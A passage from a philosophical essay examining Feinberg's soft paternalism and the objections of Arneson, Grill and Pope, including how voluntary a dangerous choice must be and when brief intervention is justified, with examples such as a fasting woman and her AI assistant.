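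This gives a different account of the woman who tells her assistant on day one of her fast to ignore any later request for a lift home. For Feinberg, if her instruction was voluntary enough, it still has some authority over her on day nine, so whoever sends the car may need to justify it on grounds of humanity, as Boris's wife would. Most people would surely send the car, and Mill's point about evidence gives a simpler explanation of why.

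### The objection that no right is absolute

By 2005 Arneson had given up hard antipaternalism. He thought Feinberg had made the best available case against hard paternalism, but that it failed.

Arneson's main objection is that any right covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. A right not to be robbed covers a spare shirt button. A right not to be killed covers a man who is shot for target practice two seconds before he would have hit the ground after falling from a tall building. The right against paternalism protects people's interest in running their own lives. A seat-belt law does very little damage to that interest, while a theocracy that dictates almost every choice destroys it. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to insist on upholding the right when the interference is tiny and the benefit to the same person is huge.

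Feinberg's comparison with the fishing boat explains why a small infringement is still an infringement, but not why it would always be wrong to commit one to save the person's life. His remarks about Boris's wife also suggest he did not think rights settle every question about what a private person should do. Arneson says he is unsure how strong a right Feinberg meant to claim outside the criminal law.

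### Sovereign nations and confused people

Arneson also argues that the comparison with nations supports hard antipaternalism better than it supports Feinberg's view. National sovereignty protects a country's policies even when they rest on dreams and delusions. If Mexico based its economic policies on demonstrably false theories, nobody would say that the United States could send in troops to stop it. If personal sovereignty works the same way, it should protect the man who wrongly believes that the bridge is safe.

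A defender of Feinberg could say that a drunk or delirious person is more like a country whose government has collapsed, where outsiders have a better claim to step in. This helps with the man with the knife, but not with people who are sober and mistaken, because a government that has its facts wrong is still a government. Feinberg never claimed that the analogy was exact, but his principle allows others to stop people for ignorance alone, and the analogy does not support that.

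Arneson thinks this leaves Feinberg having to argue against both hard antipaternalists and hard paternalists. He can't accuse hard antipaternalists of caring too little about people's good, because he too would let people destroy themselves if they chose to do it voluntarily. Nor can he rely on self-determination alone against hard paternalists, since he does not respect every choice people make for themselves. So his position depends almost entirely on the importance of voluntariness. Arneson doubts that voluntariness matters so much, because people can have excellent lives through luck without ever making a careful choice, and people who choose with great care can still meet disaster every time through bad luck.

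### Good choosers and bad choosers

People differ in how well they choose, largely because of genes and upbringing they did not pick. Arneson says that a perfectly prudent person would gain almost nothing from paternalistic laws, while people who choose badly could gain a lot from sensible ones. Bad choosers also tend to have worse lives, so if justice requires giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, that counts in favour of hard paternalism. Soft paternalism would protect bad choosers from some mistakes, but not from terrible choices that are voluntary enough. Arneson therefore suspects that antipaternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers".

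He concedes that the argument belongs to the part of morality concerned with people's well-being, so someone who believes in a right to decide may accept the unequal results. The argument also assumes that the laws are sensible, since bad choosers might be the people least able to avoid the damage from foolish ones. It is still a serious objection to defending antipaternalism as a kindness to ordinary people, and Feinberg's ideal of the sovereign individual does nothing to make the outcome fairer.

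### Bright clothing in the hunting season

Some laws require people who enter the woods during hunting season to wear bright clothing, so that hunters do not shoot them by accident. Such a law looks both paternalistic and sensible. Feinberg responds to apparent counterexamples like this one by arguing either that the law is not reasonable after all or that its justification is not really hard paternalism.

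Feinberg looks for a law's "implicit rationale", the purpose that best explains how it works in practice, whether or not the legislators had it in mind. A ban on a dangerous food dye, for example, frustrates a few people who would accept some risk of cancer for redder strawberries. But Feinberg thinks its purpose is to give the great majority the safe food they want, and that the frustration of the few is a by-product. He would defend the clothing law in a similar way. Some people would wear drab clothes in the woods without thinking, so their risk would not be voluntary. Others would need treatment at public expense, and a hunter who shot somebody would have to live with having done so.

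Feinberg cannot justify every popular law with this method. He finds compulsory motorcycle helmets difficult because he does not think the typical rider is ignorant or irrational. A licensing course with films of crashes and a written test could ensure that riders understood the risk, and compulsory insurance could cover the public costs. The best remaining argument for a helmet law is that it would spare other people distress, especially the driver who hits a rider and sees him die. Feinberg is not certain that this distress justifies the law. If it doesn't, he would rather have no criminal law on helmets and let the state educate, test, license, tax and insure riders.

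Arneson tests the clothing law by removing the other reasons for it one at a time. He supposes that everyone knows about the danger, that reckless young people go into the woods in drab clothing for the thrill, and that the state makes them buy insurance. He also supposes that the hunters take proper care and feel no guilt if they hit someone. He still thinks the law is obviously good, and he concludes that preventing harm to the reckless people is enough to justify it.

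These conditions are so artificial that they tell us little about real hunting laws. But Feinberg says that a person's own good is never a reason for a criminal prohibition of a voluntary choice, so his claim must hold in unrealistic cases too. Not everyone may share Arneson's reaction, though. People who admire dangerous sports may think that a hiker who knowingly accepts the risk should be free to take it, as a climber is.

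### What Arneson would put in its place

Arneson's most uncomfortable example is Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or finding that somebody else has adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home. Tom is not mentally ill, and he knows he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg must say he has a right to carry it out. Arneson praises Feinberg for not avoiding the problem by declaring that nobody could make such a choice voluntarily, but thinks the conclusion is badly wrong.

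Arneson's alternative is a secular version of the idea that life is sacred. He thinks that being alive is a precious opportunity for most people, and that each person has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for themselves or for others. The duty weakens as the opportunity shrinks, so a dying person in severe pain may end his life, but Tom may not. Arneson would consider coercion only when someone falls far short of this duty, not to make people live well in general.

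Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, agrees that this fits common intuitions about imaginary cases. But he worries that it needs an "ideal-regarding" idea of a person's interests, in which an ideal of how to live helps to settle what is good for someone, whatever that person wants. Edmundson allows that the drawbacks of this idea may be worth accepting, but says Feinberg thought them serious enough to make a powerful case against paternalism.

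Feinberg's own idea of a person's good is much closer to what the person wants. If someone's deepest desire is to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, that is his good, though Feinberg also thinks nearly everyone needs things like health and money to pursue whatever they want. Arneson suggests this helps explain why Feinberg so readily puts rights ahead of a person's good, which seems less important if it is only the satisfaction of desires. An ideal strict enough to overrule Tom might also be used against hermits, mountaineers and people who fast for religious reasons. Arneson's wide margin is meant to prevent that, but somebody would still have to decide who had fallen below it.

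### Giving a person's own good no weight

In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) makes a different kind of objection. He assumes for the sake of argument that people are right about their own good, and attacks Feinberg's claim that paternalistic reasons never have "any weight on the scales at all". A person's good is normally a reason to help her, but antipaternalists treat that reason as if it did not exist when helping would interfere with a sufficiently voluntary choice. Grill calls this invalidation.

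One of Grill's cases concerns a stunt performer whose perfectly voluntary stunt endangers her own health and, slightly, that of a passer-by who has not agreed to the risk. Suppose that her liberty counts 10 points against stopping her, while the risk to the passer-by counts 8 points in favour and the risk to herself 3. (Grill does not use numbers.) Together the two risks outweigh her liberty by 11 to 10, so others should stop her. If her own good does not count, they must let her go ahead, because 8 is less than 10. She might agree that her health is worth 3 points and disagree only about the passer-by. A soft paternalist can reply that the risk to her health is hers to take, so nobody may use it to tip the balance against her. But this reply mostly repeats the principle that Grill is questioning.

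In another case, a calm and intelligent woman has studied a bridge and wrongly concludes that it is safe, while others who have studied it more thoroughly are confident it will collapse. Grill argues that because her choice is so voluntary, antipaternalists must let her die. This argument works better against other antipaternalists than against Feinberg, who thinks a factual mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary when the danger is close to certain, and who requires more voluntariness when the stakes are higher.

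Grill calls this rising standard a compromise. The size of the harm cannot directly justify stopping someone, but it helps to decide whether her choice deserves protection, so her good still counts indirectly. Feinberg's standard would also accept a much less voluntary choice to play Russian roulette with five players than to carry out a carefully planned suicide, because each player runs only about a fifth of the risk. Grill finds this absurd, and thinks the value of the liberty at stake should matter more than how voluntary the choice is.

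Grill also asks why soft paternalism treats adults so differently from young teenagers. Most people weigh a fourteen-year-old's liberty against her welfare and sometimes put her welfare first. Grill sees no reason to stop weighing the two when she grows up, even if her liberty should then count for more. The legal age of adulthood can't be the reason, because a moral principle should help decide what that age ought to be.

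Grill's last objection is about the threshold. If a suicidal person's choice is just short of voluntary enough, stopping her is clearly right, because saving her life counts in full. If she then learns one more small fact, her choice may pass the threshold, and stopping her becomes clearly wrong, because saving her life counts for nothing. He suggests that antipaternalists could avoid this jump by letting a person's good count more as her choice becomes less voluntary. Feinberg would then have to give up the absolute ban, since few choices are perfectly voluntary.

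These objections are stronger against the claim that a person's good never counts than against the claim that it should rarely be decisive. Grill thinks we should very often let people make their own mistakes, and Arneson argues only that paternalism can sometimes be acceptable or required, not that it is generally a good policy.

### Legislators and private helpers

Feinberg was writing about what legislators may make a crime. He accepted some other kinds of pressure, and would have let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. He said that the need to protect people from their own nonvoluntary choices is never a reason to punish them. That need can justify milder measures, such as cancelling a contract or issuing a temporary restraining order. It also gives legislators a reason not to punish a bystander who interferes with an apparently demented suicide attempt.

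The argument from sovereignty applies to an AI assistant even though an assistant cannot send anyone to prison. Arneson notes that Feinberg does not say whether a private person may act for paternalistic reasons, for instance by exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a friend so that she won't take it up. But if the woman planning her fast has the right to decide what happens in her own life, she has it against her neighbours and her assistant as well as the government. An assistant that cancelled a booking she had made herself, when her choice was voluntary enough, would violate that right. The argument also counts against lying to her, because false information would make her next choice less voluntary.

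Feinberg says that people's sovereignty over their bodies includes a right to have an operation if they choose it "and the surgeon is willing". A state that forbade a willing surgeon to sterilise a consenting adult would infringe the patient's autonomy, but a surgeon who refused to operate would not. On this view, an assistant that refused to write the fasting schedule would not violate the woman's sovereignty either. A law that forbade every assistant to write one would be what Feinberg calls indirect paternalism, since it would restrict one party to protect another, as a law against high interest rates restricts lenders to protect borrowers. But Feinberg's reason for letting the surgeon refuse is respect for the surgeon's own autonomy, and it is not obvious that an AI system has any autonomy to respect.

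If the woman is delirious or has been badly misled, the drunken deal is the closer comparison. Feinberg still counts harm as self-inflicted when other people supply only tools or assistance, but he says enough assistance makes it something both parties do. Booking a cabin probably leaves the harm self-inflicted, but managing her fast from day to day might not. The more the assistant does, the more it resembles A going ahead with the deal while B is drunk, which A should not do because he would be wronging B.

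## How voluntary a dangerous choice must be

In the drunken deal, A wrongs B only if drink has spoiled B's consent badly enough, and Feinberg explains what counts as "badly enough" in chapter 20 of *Harm to Self*. He treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. His scale runs from a man whom an explosion sends reeling, who has not chosen anything, to a calm adult who knows every relevant fact and is under no pressure. Nearly all real choices lie in between, so a soft paternalist has to say how voluntary a dangerous choice must be before others have to leave it alone. Feinberg argues that this threshold varies.

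### Foolish risks and unchosen risks

People easily slide from "that is a crazy thing to do" to "he can't really want to do it". Feinberg keeps the two thoughts apart, and he starts with what makes a risk reasonable. He lists five considerations:

1. how probable the harm is;
2. how serious it would be;
3. how probable it is that the risky act will achieve the person's goal;
4. how much that goal is worth to the person;
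5. how necessary the risk is, or whether there is a safer way to the same goal.

A risk is less reasonable when the harm is more likely or more serious. It is more reasonable when success is more likely, the goal is more valuable, or there is no safer route. The calculation about the man on the bridge included the first four considerations but not whether he had a safer route, such as another bridge half a mile upstream.

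Outsiders can often check the probabilities, the seriousness of the harm and the alternatives. They have much more trouble judging what the goal is worth to the person, which Feinberg calls the "intimately personal factor". He asks how anyone else could work out whether trying to write a novel is worth two years without an income. He doubts that even the writer could calculate it, since at some point a person just wants one thing more than another.

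Feinberg says it may be reasonable to drive at fifty through a twenty-mile-an-hour zone to get a pregnant wife to the maternity ward, but not to drive at sixty to reach a party on time. A man with a bad heart may reasonably keep working hard at something important to him, even if he would live longer with a quiet life. But nobody needs to know much about a man's values to see that he shouldn't cut off his arm with a power saw to cure an infected finger.

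Feinberg's question about voluntariness is separate, and he combines the two in a grid.

| | More or less voluntary | Much less than voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable risk** | Driving a car, crossing a street. Nobody would interfere. | A drunk man orders a ham sandwich. Nobody would interfere. |
| **Unreasonable risk** | Smoking, perhaps. Hard paternalists would interfere and soft paternalists would not. | A drunk man drives at high speed on an empty private road. Both would interfere. |

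The two kinds of paternalist disagree only about unreasonable risks that people take voluntarily. If there were no such risks, they would have no dispute. Feinberg is unsure whether smoking is an example, and he asks whether there are any such risks.

Feinberg distinguishes being unreasonable from being irrational. An irrational person, in his sense, has some gross incapacity, such as delusions or an inability to connect means with ends, and his choices are not really his own. An unreasonable person is competent but foolish, reckless or short-sighted, and others can blame him for it.

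Not every foolish act by a competent person is voluntary. A normally careful man who wakes with a terrible hangover may have drunk too much by mistake because he lost count. But a reckless man who sees nothing wrong with recklessness and never regrets it is acting in character, and Feinberg is inclined to say he acts voluntarily but unreasonably. A smoker who lights another cigarette while wishing he wouldn't is a more puzzling case. Feinberg thinks forcing him to stop would infringe his autonomy, though the smoker may ask others in advance to restrain him, as Odysseus asked to be tied to the mast.

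Feinberg is most interested in people who reject prudence on purpose. Someone may prefer a short life of adventure to a long, careful one, and never weigh the risks and benefits of any particular adventure because he finds doing so dull. Stopping him on the ground that the preference isn't really his would rest on a false claim, and Feinberg thinks that stopping him while admitting that it is his would be even worse. He quotes a passage about Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights* that Arneson wrote when he still opposed paternalism. Compulsory psychotherapy might rid Heathcliff of his passion for Catherine and make him much better at running his life, but Arneson thought that nobody was entitled to impose it on him.

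Feinberg and Ten both point out that a stranger who calls a plan foolish may only be judging it by his own goals. Foolishness can still be limited evidence of impaired reasoning. Feinberg says the state may never stop someone merely for taking a risk, even an extreme one. The risk must also be so unreasonable, in the parts outsiders can check, that it suggests impaired reasoning. This is close to the inference Mill complained of in the lunacy courts, but those courts took harmless oddities as signs of madness, while Feinberg requires both extreme danger and a glaring mismatch between means and ends.

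### Why Aristotle's standards do not fit

Aristotle called an act voluntary if the person knew the facts of the situation and was not physically forced. By this standard, a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm acts voluntarily, and so does a man who does something shameful because a tyrant threatens to kill his parents and children. Infants, animals, drunkards and people in a rage can also act voluntarily.

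Feinberg finds Aristotle's standard far too low for deciding when others may stop someone for the person's own good. Under that standard, B's drunken consent to A's proposal would be voluntary if he knew all the facts. The standard is plausible for Aristotle's purpose, which was deciding whom to praise or blame, since a captain who throws his cargo overboard may deserve credit for good judgment.

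Aristotle also had a stricter notion, deliberate choice, which requires time, information, a clear head and well-developed reasoning. Feinberg borrowed it in his 1971 article and drew a lot of criticism. By the time of *Harm to Self* he agreed that it was too demanding. Few acts would meet it, so others could interfere with dangerous conduct very often, and soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard paternalism.

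He then collects every defect that counts against voluntariness for any legal or moral purpose, and sorts them into five groups:

- **Incompetence**, as in infancy, insanity, severe intellectual disability or coma.
- **Coercion**, which includes threats, the prospect of some natural disaster, and pressure from a much stronger party in a bargain.
- **Manipulation** of a subtler kind, such as subliminal messages or a suggestion planted under hypnosis.
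- **Ignorance or mistake**, either about the circumstances or about the likely consequences of the options.
- **Temporary distortion**, which covers impulse, tiredness, agitation, strong passion, depression, alcohol, pain, compulsion and lack of time.

The philosopher Joan Callahan, in *Paternalism and Voluntariness* (1986), complained that writers often treated nonvoluntary choice and incompetence as the same thing, and she cited Feinberg's 1971 article as an example. The list in *Harm to Self* avoids that confusion. A competent person may still be badly informed, which seems the most likely problem with the thirty-day fast. A bystander who checked only that the woman was sane and sober would miss that problem.

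Feinberg thinks a choice free of every defect on the list is an impossible ideal, and that most readers will struggle to remember making one. Each requirement also has exceptions. A headache may spoil a person's consent to a complicated contract, but not his decision to take an aspirin. Judges at a boxing match can decide voluntarily even though they have only a minute. A man who stops doing favours for someone who has wronged him may do so voluntarily while angry. If false beliefs about consequences always made a choice nonvoluntary, no one who lost a bet would have gambled voluntarily.

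Feinberg keeps one distinction from Aristotle, between acting *in* ignorance, where a person lacks a fact but would do the same if they knew it, and acting *because of* ignorance, where knowing the fact would change their mind. Only the second kind makes a choice less voluntary. If Feinberg also counts the first kind as a defect, it is because bystanders usually can't tell the two apart and want to be sure.

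Feinberg considers judging a choice's voluntariness solely by whether it faithfully expresses the person's settled values. He thinks this test is useful in most contexts and explains why the adventurer's choices are voluntary. But it has exceptions, because someone may deliberately act out of character for some momentary purpose.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

Feinberg varies the standard of voluntariness because no single degree of it works for every purpose. How voluntary a choice must be depends on what is at stake and on why someone is asking, and he gives rules of thumb for setting the standard.

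The riskier the conduct, the more voluntary it must be. Suppose B is spreading cherry jam on his toast and thinks it is strawberry. A might kindly tell him, but may not stop him by force. If B is pouring arsenic on his eggs, A must intervene to find out whether B knows what it is, whereas Mill said only that a passer-by "might" seize the man at the bridge. If B does know, in the fullest sense, A may no longer prevent him.

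The graver or more probable the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Feinberg says that a 20 per cent chance of serious injury calls for a lower standard of voluntariness than a 50 per cent chance. If a person risks only scratches or a cold, others can let him go ahead even when he is quite muddled.

Feinberg also imagines a very drunk man about to jump into a pond. The man thinks it is dangerously deep but pleasantly warm, when it is really shallow and icy. A bystander may tell him that he won't enjoy it but may not hold him back. The man's judgment is very poor, since he is drunk and believes he is risking his life, but Feinberg would let him jump because no serious harm will follow. Soft paternalists, Feinberg says, have no general objection to nonvoluntary behaviour. If the water were a stream deep enough to drown in, the bystander should question him carefully before letting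 him go on.

The second rule is that the more irrevocable the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. Others can often undo a loss of money or treat an illness, but if they let someone die because they wrongly judged the choice to be free, they can never correct the mistake. Feinberg adds that all deaths are equally irrevocable but not equally harmful. An old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness might therefore have to meet a lower standard of voluntariness to choose death than a depressed young person would. But the standard always has a minimum, and if others know only that someone is risking death, they should apply a strict standard until they learn more.

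Feinberg considers someone about to start taking heroin. He assumes that the drug is legal, so that the law adds no dangers of its own, and that it is as addictive as people commonly think. If the person doesn't know that heroin is addictive, his choice falls well short of voluntary. It also falls short if he knows this but thinks he can keep to a steady, moderate habit, as people do with coffee. Suppose he learns the truth, can afford the drug for life, accepts that it may kill him, and still wants it. Feinberg says his choice is now much closer to voluntary, but may still not be voluntary enough if he knows the danger only as a fact and hasn't grasped it emotionally. Talking to advanced addicts, or to people who have tried to give up, might help him do so. If he understands all this emotionally as well as intellectually and still doesn't waver, his choice is voluntary even by the raised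 standard.

The last rule is that the standard must suit special circumstances. Courts, for example, may invalidate a will because of pressure too slight to invalidate a confession. Feinberg imagines a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut it to ten years if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment, and he nervously agrees. Compared with a free man he had little real choice, since the prospect of forty-one more years was almost as coercive as a gunman's threat. But if one takes prison as given, he may have chosen freely, provided that nobody drugged him, threatened him with solitary confinement or lied about the danger. Feinberg says the purpose of the inquiry should decide whether to compare him with a free man or take prison as given.

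Callahan thinks that prison conditions can be so terrible that others should presume any consent given there to be defective. She still argues that barring prisoners from research open to free people is unjustified paternalism. She has a similar concern about Margaret, who wants to join a toxicity study for the money. Unless Margaret has another acceptable way to earn it, refusing her forces her to stay in the circumstances that limited her choice. This is a good objection to protecting people by taking away the best of their bad options, but it doesn't stop researchers from exploiting them, which Callahan treats as a separate problem.

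### The person who does not know of a safer route

Feinberg tells bystanders to consider how serious and how probable the harm is. He then asks whether an unreasonable risk should raise the standard of voluntariness further, and his answer depends on why the risk is unreasonable.

If bystanders object that the goal isn't worth the danger, their objection shouldn't affect whether the person's choice counts as voluntary enough, because that would bring their values into a test of his will. But if he doesn't know about a much safer way to reach the same goal, his choice is less voluntary than it looked, because he never decided against the safer way. When the danger is very high, his choice may not be voluntary enough until someone tells him about the safer way.

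Most people, once warned of the danger, will gratefully take the safer way. A few will prefer the dangerous one for its own sake, perhaps without being able to say why, and Feinberg holds that others must let them go ahead. He makes an exception only when the preference is so bizarre that it raises a suspicion of insanity.

The woman planning her fast may not know that some clinics supervise long fasts, so telling her could make her choice more voluntary even if she decides against one. She might say that she wants to be alone and that having nurses around would defeat the purpose. On Feinberg's account that is a good answer, and nobody is entitled to demand a more sensible one.

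### One mistake at three levels of danger

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules combine. Carla is a sober adult who believes that the sandy path to an island stays dry all day. A fisherman on the shore sees her setting out and knows that the tide covers the path. She makes the same mistake in each version of the story, and only the stakes change. The score for each harm is a rough guess at how bad it would be for her, with wet boots scored as 1.

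| What the tide may do | Probability | Score | Probability × score | What her mistake means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soak her boots | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Her choice is voluntary enough. The fisherman may call out but not hold her. |
| Strand her overnight, so that she falls ill and recovers | 20% | 100 | 20 | Her choice is doubtful. He should make sure that she has heard and understood. |
| Drown her | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | Her choice is not voluntary enough. He may hold her until she knows about the tide. |

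Although drowning is the least probable of the three harms, it calls for the strictest standard of voluntariness because it is so much worse than the others. It is also irrevocable, which would raise the standard further even if its score were lower. The figures are cruder than anything in Feinberg, who thought that degrees of voluntariness might not be measurable even in principle.

Suppose the fisherman tells Carla about the tide, and she replies that she knows, that she has wanted for years to see a bird on the island, and that she'll run. If the danger of drowning is still 5 per cent, the second-to-last column still shows 500, but the fisherman no longer has a reason to hold her. A risk of 500 might be enough by itself to justify holding her under a hard paternalist rule, but under Feinberg's rules it only determines how good her understanding has to be.

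### Whether the moving standard hides hard paternalism

Grill called the rising standard a compromise. A sceptic can go further and argue that if the standard rises far enough, no actual person will meet it, and soft paternalists will stop the same people that hard paternalists would.

Feinberg grants on page 119 that his rule may look like a compromise with hard paternalism. He replies that soft paternalists aim to protect people from harms they have "not truly chosen to suffer or to risk suffering", rather than simply to prevent harm or simply to prevent confused choices. He thinks raising the standard of voluntariness for graver harms serves that aim, because the graver the harm, the more others owe it to a person to make sure that he has chosen it.

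A hard paternalist could claim the same purpose for the rule and still require a perfectly voluntary choice. A better test of the standard is whether the person could meet it by learning something, sobering up or thinking it over, without changing what they want. The man with the arsenic and the man with the heroin can both do so. The woman planning her fast can too, without persuading anyone that a month alone is worth it, if she understands how the fast could kill her, knows of safer ways to fast, and isn't acting under pressure or in a passing mood.

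Feinberg's rules mostly pass this test, but they could fail in places. One is the treatment of "bizarre" preferences, since what seems bizarre depends on who is judging. Another is the demand that the heroin user take the danger to heart. A sceptical official could always say that the man hasn't fully felt it yet and send him to meet another addict. Feinberg clearly doesn't intend this, but he gives no rule for when to stop.

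His wording is also inconsistent. He states the rule as a demand that dangerous choices be *more voluntary*, but he often defends it as a demand for *better evidence* that they are voluntary, as when he says that irrevocable acts call for greater care in testing. The demand for evidence is much easier to defend. A pharmacist checks a prescription for morphine more carefully than one for hand cream, and this does not imply that she disapproves of pain relief.

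The two ideas give different answers when there is nothing left to find out about a person's condition. Suppose a man has had exactly three glasses of wine and is slightly muddled. His choice would be voluntary enough if he were choosing a film, but perhaps not if he were choosing to swim across a dangerous river. More evidence about the wine won't help, but it does help to distinguish acting while muddled from acting because he is muddled. The question is then whether he would swim the river sober, which is usually uncertain. If his friends know that he swims it every summer, the wine gives them less reason to think the choice isn't his, though it also makes him more likely to drown. On this reading, the higher the stakes, the surer others must be that the impairment isn't causing the choice. That seems the best version of Feinberg's view, although it isn't quite what he wrote.

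### The charge that Feinberg stretched the concept

In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005), the American legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues more broadly that Feinberg's defence of sensible laws without hard paternalism seems to work only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. If hard paternalism is the true reason for a public health law, Pope argues, the law's defenders should say so, so that others can criticise that reason openly.

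A note in Pope's (2002) dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, quotes a remark about two ways to overrule a competent person. One is to deny that others ought to respect her wishes. The other is to redefine competence until she no longer has it, which sounds kinder and attracts less argument. Someone could misuse a standard of voluntariness that rises with the danger in the same way, by raising it until she fails to meet it.

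The way we describe an act can have a similar effect. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, gives the example of a person about to eat an apple that only a bystander knows is poisoned. She wants to eat an apple but not a poisoned one, so the bystander may stop her. Pope notes that the more the description includes, the less voluntary the act becomes. That is harmless here, because she doesn't know about the poison. But a zealous official could use the same method to revive the argument that smokers, who don't want cancer, don't really choose to smoke. Feinberg's remark about losing bets is a defence against this, since a gambler who knows the odds has chosen to risk losing, even though he has not chosen to lose.

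Pope's charge is stronger against laws than against bystanders, because a law has to treat everyone alike. The rule about bright clothing in the hunting season also binds the hiker who has thought carefully about the danger and likes his brown coat. Feinberg can defend the rule as soft paternalism only by pointing to the hikers who haven't thought about the danger. The fisherman doesn't need to generalise, because he can ask Carla. So even if Feinberg did stretch soft paternalism to save some popular laws, his rules for judging one person's choice could still be sound.

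Pope would rather defend hard paternalism openly, and he sets seven conditions for it. They include strong evidence, significant harm, a good chance that the restriction will work, and the lack of any acceptable gentler measure, such as soft paternalism. Another is that the person has little autonomy at stake in the restricted conduct, or that the large stake they have is irrational. This condition is the weak point, because officials would have to decide how much an activity should matter to someone, the judgment Feinberg thought outsiders made worst. But Pope's officials would at least have to make it in public.

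Pope reports that Feinberg "recanted" in the last volume of his series on the criminal law, published in 1988, where he conceded that it was too extreme to give paternalistic reasons no weight at all. Feinberg now accepted that a person's own good was always a relevant reason for coercion, but one so slight that it rarely, if ever, outweighed liberty. He called the concession trivial, with no obvious implications for any substantive matter. If the reason is rarely or never decisive, he is probably right that little changes in practice. But the concession does answer part of Grill's complaint. It also reduces the pressure to stretch the concept of voluntariness, because someone who gives the harm a little weight doesn't have to pretend that every interference he approves of is about voluntariness.

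### Judging without a formula

Feinberg says there is no simple mathematical formula for deciding whether a risk is reasonable. He also thinks it may be impossible, even in principle, to say which of two acts is more voluntary. His figures of 20 and 50 per cent show only which way the standard should move. He does not say how to weigh one rule against another, for instance when an old patient's death would be irrevocable but not very harmful.

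A standard with no fixed scale lets people's reactions to a goal affect their view of the person choosing it. A bystander who admires mountaineers may be satisfied after a minute's talk that a climber understands the danger. He may want a much longer conversation with someone who plans to starve in a cabin, and sincerely believe he is asking both the same question. In *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau praises *Harm to Self* as the most scrupulous critique of legal paternalism by any liberal philosopher. The book once convinced him, but he writes that he is now less sure, and that this makes him uneasy because his instincts are strongly liberal.

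Juries decide without a formula whether someone was reckless, and few people conclude from this that the idea of recklessness is meaningless. But a jury hears evidence from both sides and has to agree, while the fisherman on the shore has only his own judgment and a few minutes. Two conscientious people could apply Feinberg's rules to the woman's fast and disagree about whether her choice is voluntary enough. One might be satisfied that she has read about people dying, while the other might want her to talk to somebody who has watched it happen.

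## Stopping someone briefly to find out whether the choice is theirs

The fisherman can't tell whether Carla knows about the tide until he has spoken to her, and if she is out of earshot he may have to run after her and grab her first. At that point he doesn't know whether her choice is voluntary enough. Feinberg's principle allows temporary intervention in such cases, but this part of it needs its own defence, because some of the people stopped this way will turn out to have known exactly what they were doing.

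### The presumption of nonvoluntariness

Feinberg's defence is that there are some things people rarely do on purpose and much more often do by mistake or in a disturbed state. Until there is evidence to the contrary, anyone who sees a person about to do one of them may presume that the person isn't really choosing it, because he has got a fact wrong, is under some compulsion or has lost the capacity to decide, and that he would otherwise choose differently.

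As Feinberg reads Mill, the seizure at the unsafe bridge rests on a presumption that the man doesn't want to fall. Most people don't, so the officer can be wrong about this man and still have been right to seize him. But on this reading, Mill can no longer say that the seizure never infringes anyone's liberty, because the rare man who meant to cross despite the danger loses something, even if only a few minutes.

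The presumption doesn't depend on how rare the act is. Hardly anyone puts arsenic on his eggs, but if nine in ten of those who do it do it by mistake, a stranger seen doing it is probably mistaken. The presumption gives others a reason to step in and to question him more carefully. It doesn't by itself raise the standard of voluntariness, which depends on the danger.

Feinberg's example of a strong presumption is John Doe, whom a policeman sees about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman, or anyone else, may stop him by force. Yet Feinberg doubts that there is any act that no calm, competent and informed adult would ever choose. The reading of Mill that Feinberg preferred in 1971 allows even self-mutilation if the person truly chooses it and it doesn't directly affect anyone else's interests. So Doe must have some way to get his axe back if the choice proves to be his own.

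### Few acts support the presumption

Feinberg thinks there are few clear cases. Some involve people who blind themselves or mutilate their genitals, which doctors usually take as a sign of psychosis. Others are mistakes ordinary people typically make, such as walking onto an unsafe bridge or swimming in badly polluted water.

Surprisingly, Feinberg does not include suicide among the choices that a bystander may presume are not voluntary. People kill themselves for many reasons, some rational and some not, so a bystander who knows only that a man intends to kill himself is probably not entitled to presume anything about whether the choice is voluntary. The bystander may still stop him and ask, but the reason is how grave and irrevocable a mistake would be, not how likely it is. The bystander should therefore ask without presuming that the man is ill, since someone who presumes this will tend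 to take every answer as a sign of illness.

If a drug gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a violent, painful death, Feinberg would presume that anyone asking for it had lost his reason. He would not presume this about someone asking for a drug that, like tobacco, might cause cancer or heart disease after twenty or thirty years, because many perfectly normal people run that risk for pleasure.

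A thirty-day water fast seems closer to the suicide case than to the arsenic case. People fast for religious, political and medical reasons, and without figures on how many of them know that a long fast can kill, a stranger can't presume that the woman doesn't know. If anyone may delay her to ask, the main reason is that she could die.

### From the stop to the release

Feinberg never sets out the procedure as a list, but his remarks amount to something like this:

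1. Someone has a ground for suspicion. Either people seldom do this kind of thing on purpose, or the harm would be very grave or irrevocable. Disliking the plan is not a ground.
2. If there is no time to talk first, he stops the person.
3. He tells the person about the danger, and about any safer way to the same goal.
4. He asks whether the person knew this and still wants to go on. If the person's state of mind is in doubt, he also asks why.
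5. He judges whether the choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake, using the answers and any other evidence.
6. If it is, he lets the person go. If not, he may go on holding the person until the defect in the choice has passed.

At the bridge, this may take half a minute. Doe's case would take longer, and Feinberg imagines an official tribunal that looks into it. He thinks the tribunal should follow a more elaborate procedure, and perhaps apply stricter standards of evidence, when the danger is graver. He suggests the law of wills as a partial model.

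Feinberg does not require Doe to prove that he is competent. He thinks such a demand would pay Doe's autonomy only "a dubious compliment", so the tribunal must find out for itself whether Doe is calm, under no pressure and still of the same mind about his hand. But Feinberg also says that evidence from some source must overturn the presumption before Doe may go ahead. Both demands can be met if the investigation finds evidence either way. If it finds none, Doe apparently stays under restraint and carries much of the burden that Feinberg wanted to spare him.

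Doe can help his case by giving a reason. Feinberg says that even a bad reason is enough if it is relevant and makes the act easier to understand, and he expects a psychotic person not to have one. That expectation is probably too optimistic, since people with delusions can explain themselves at length.

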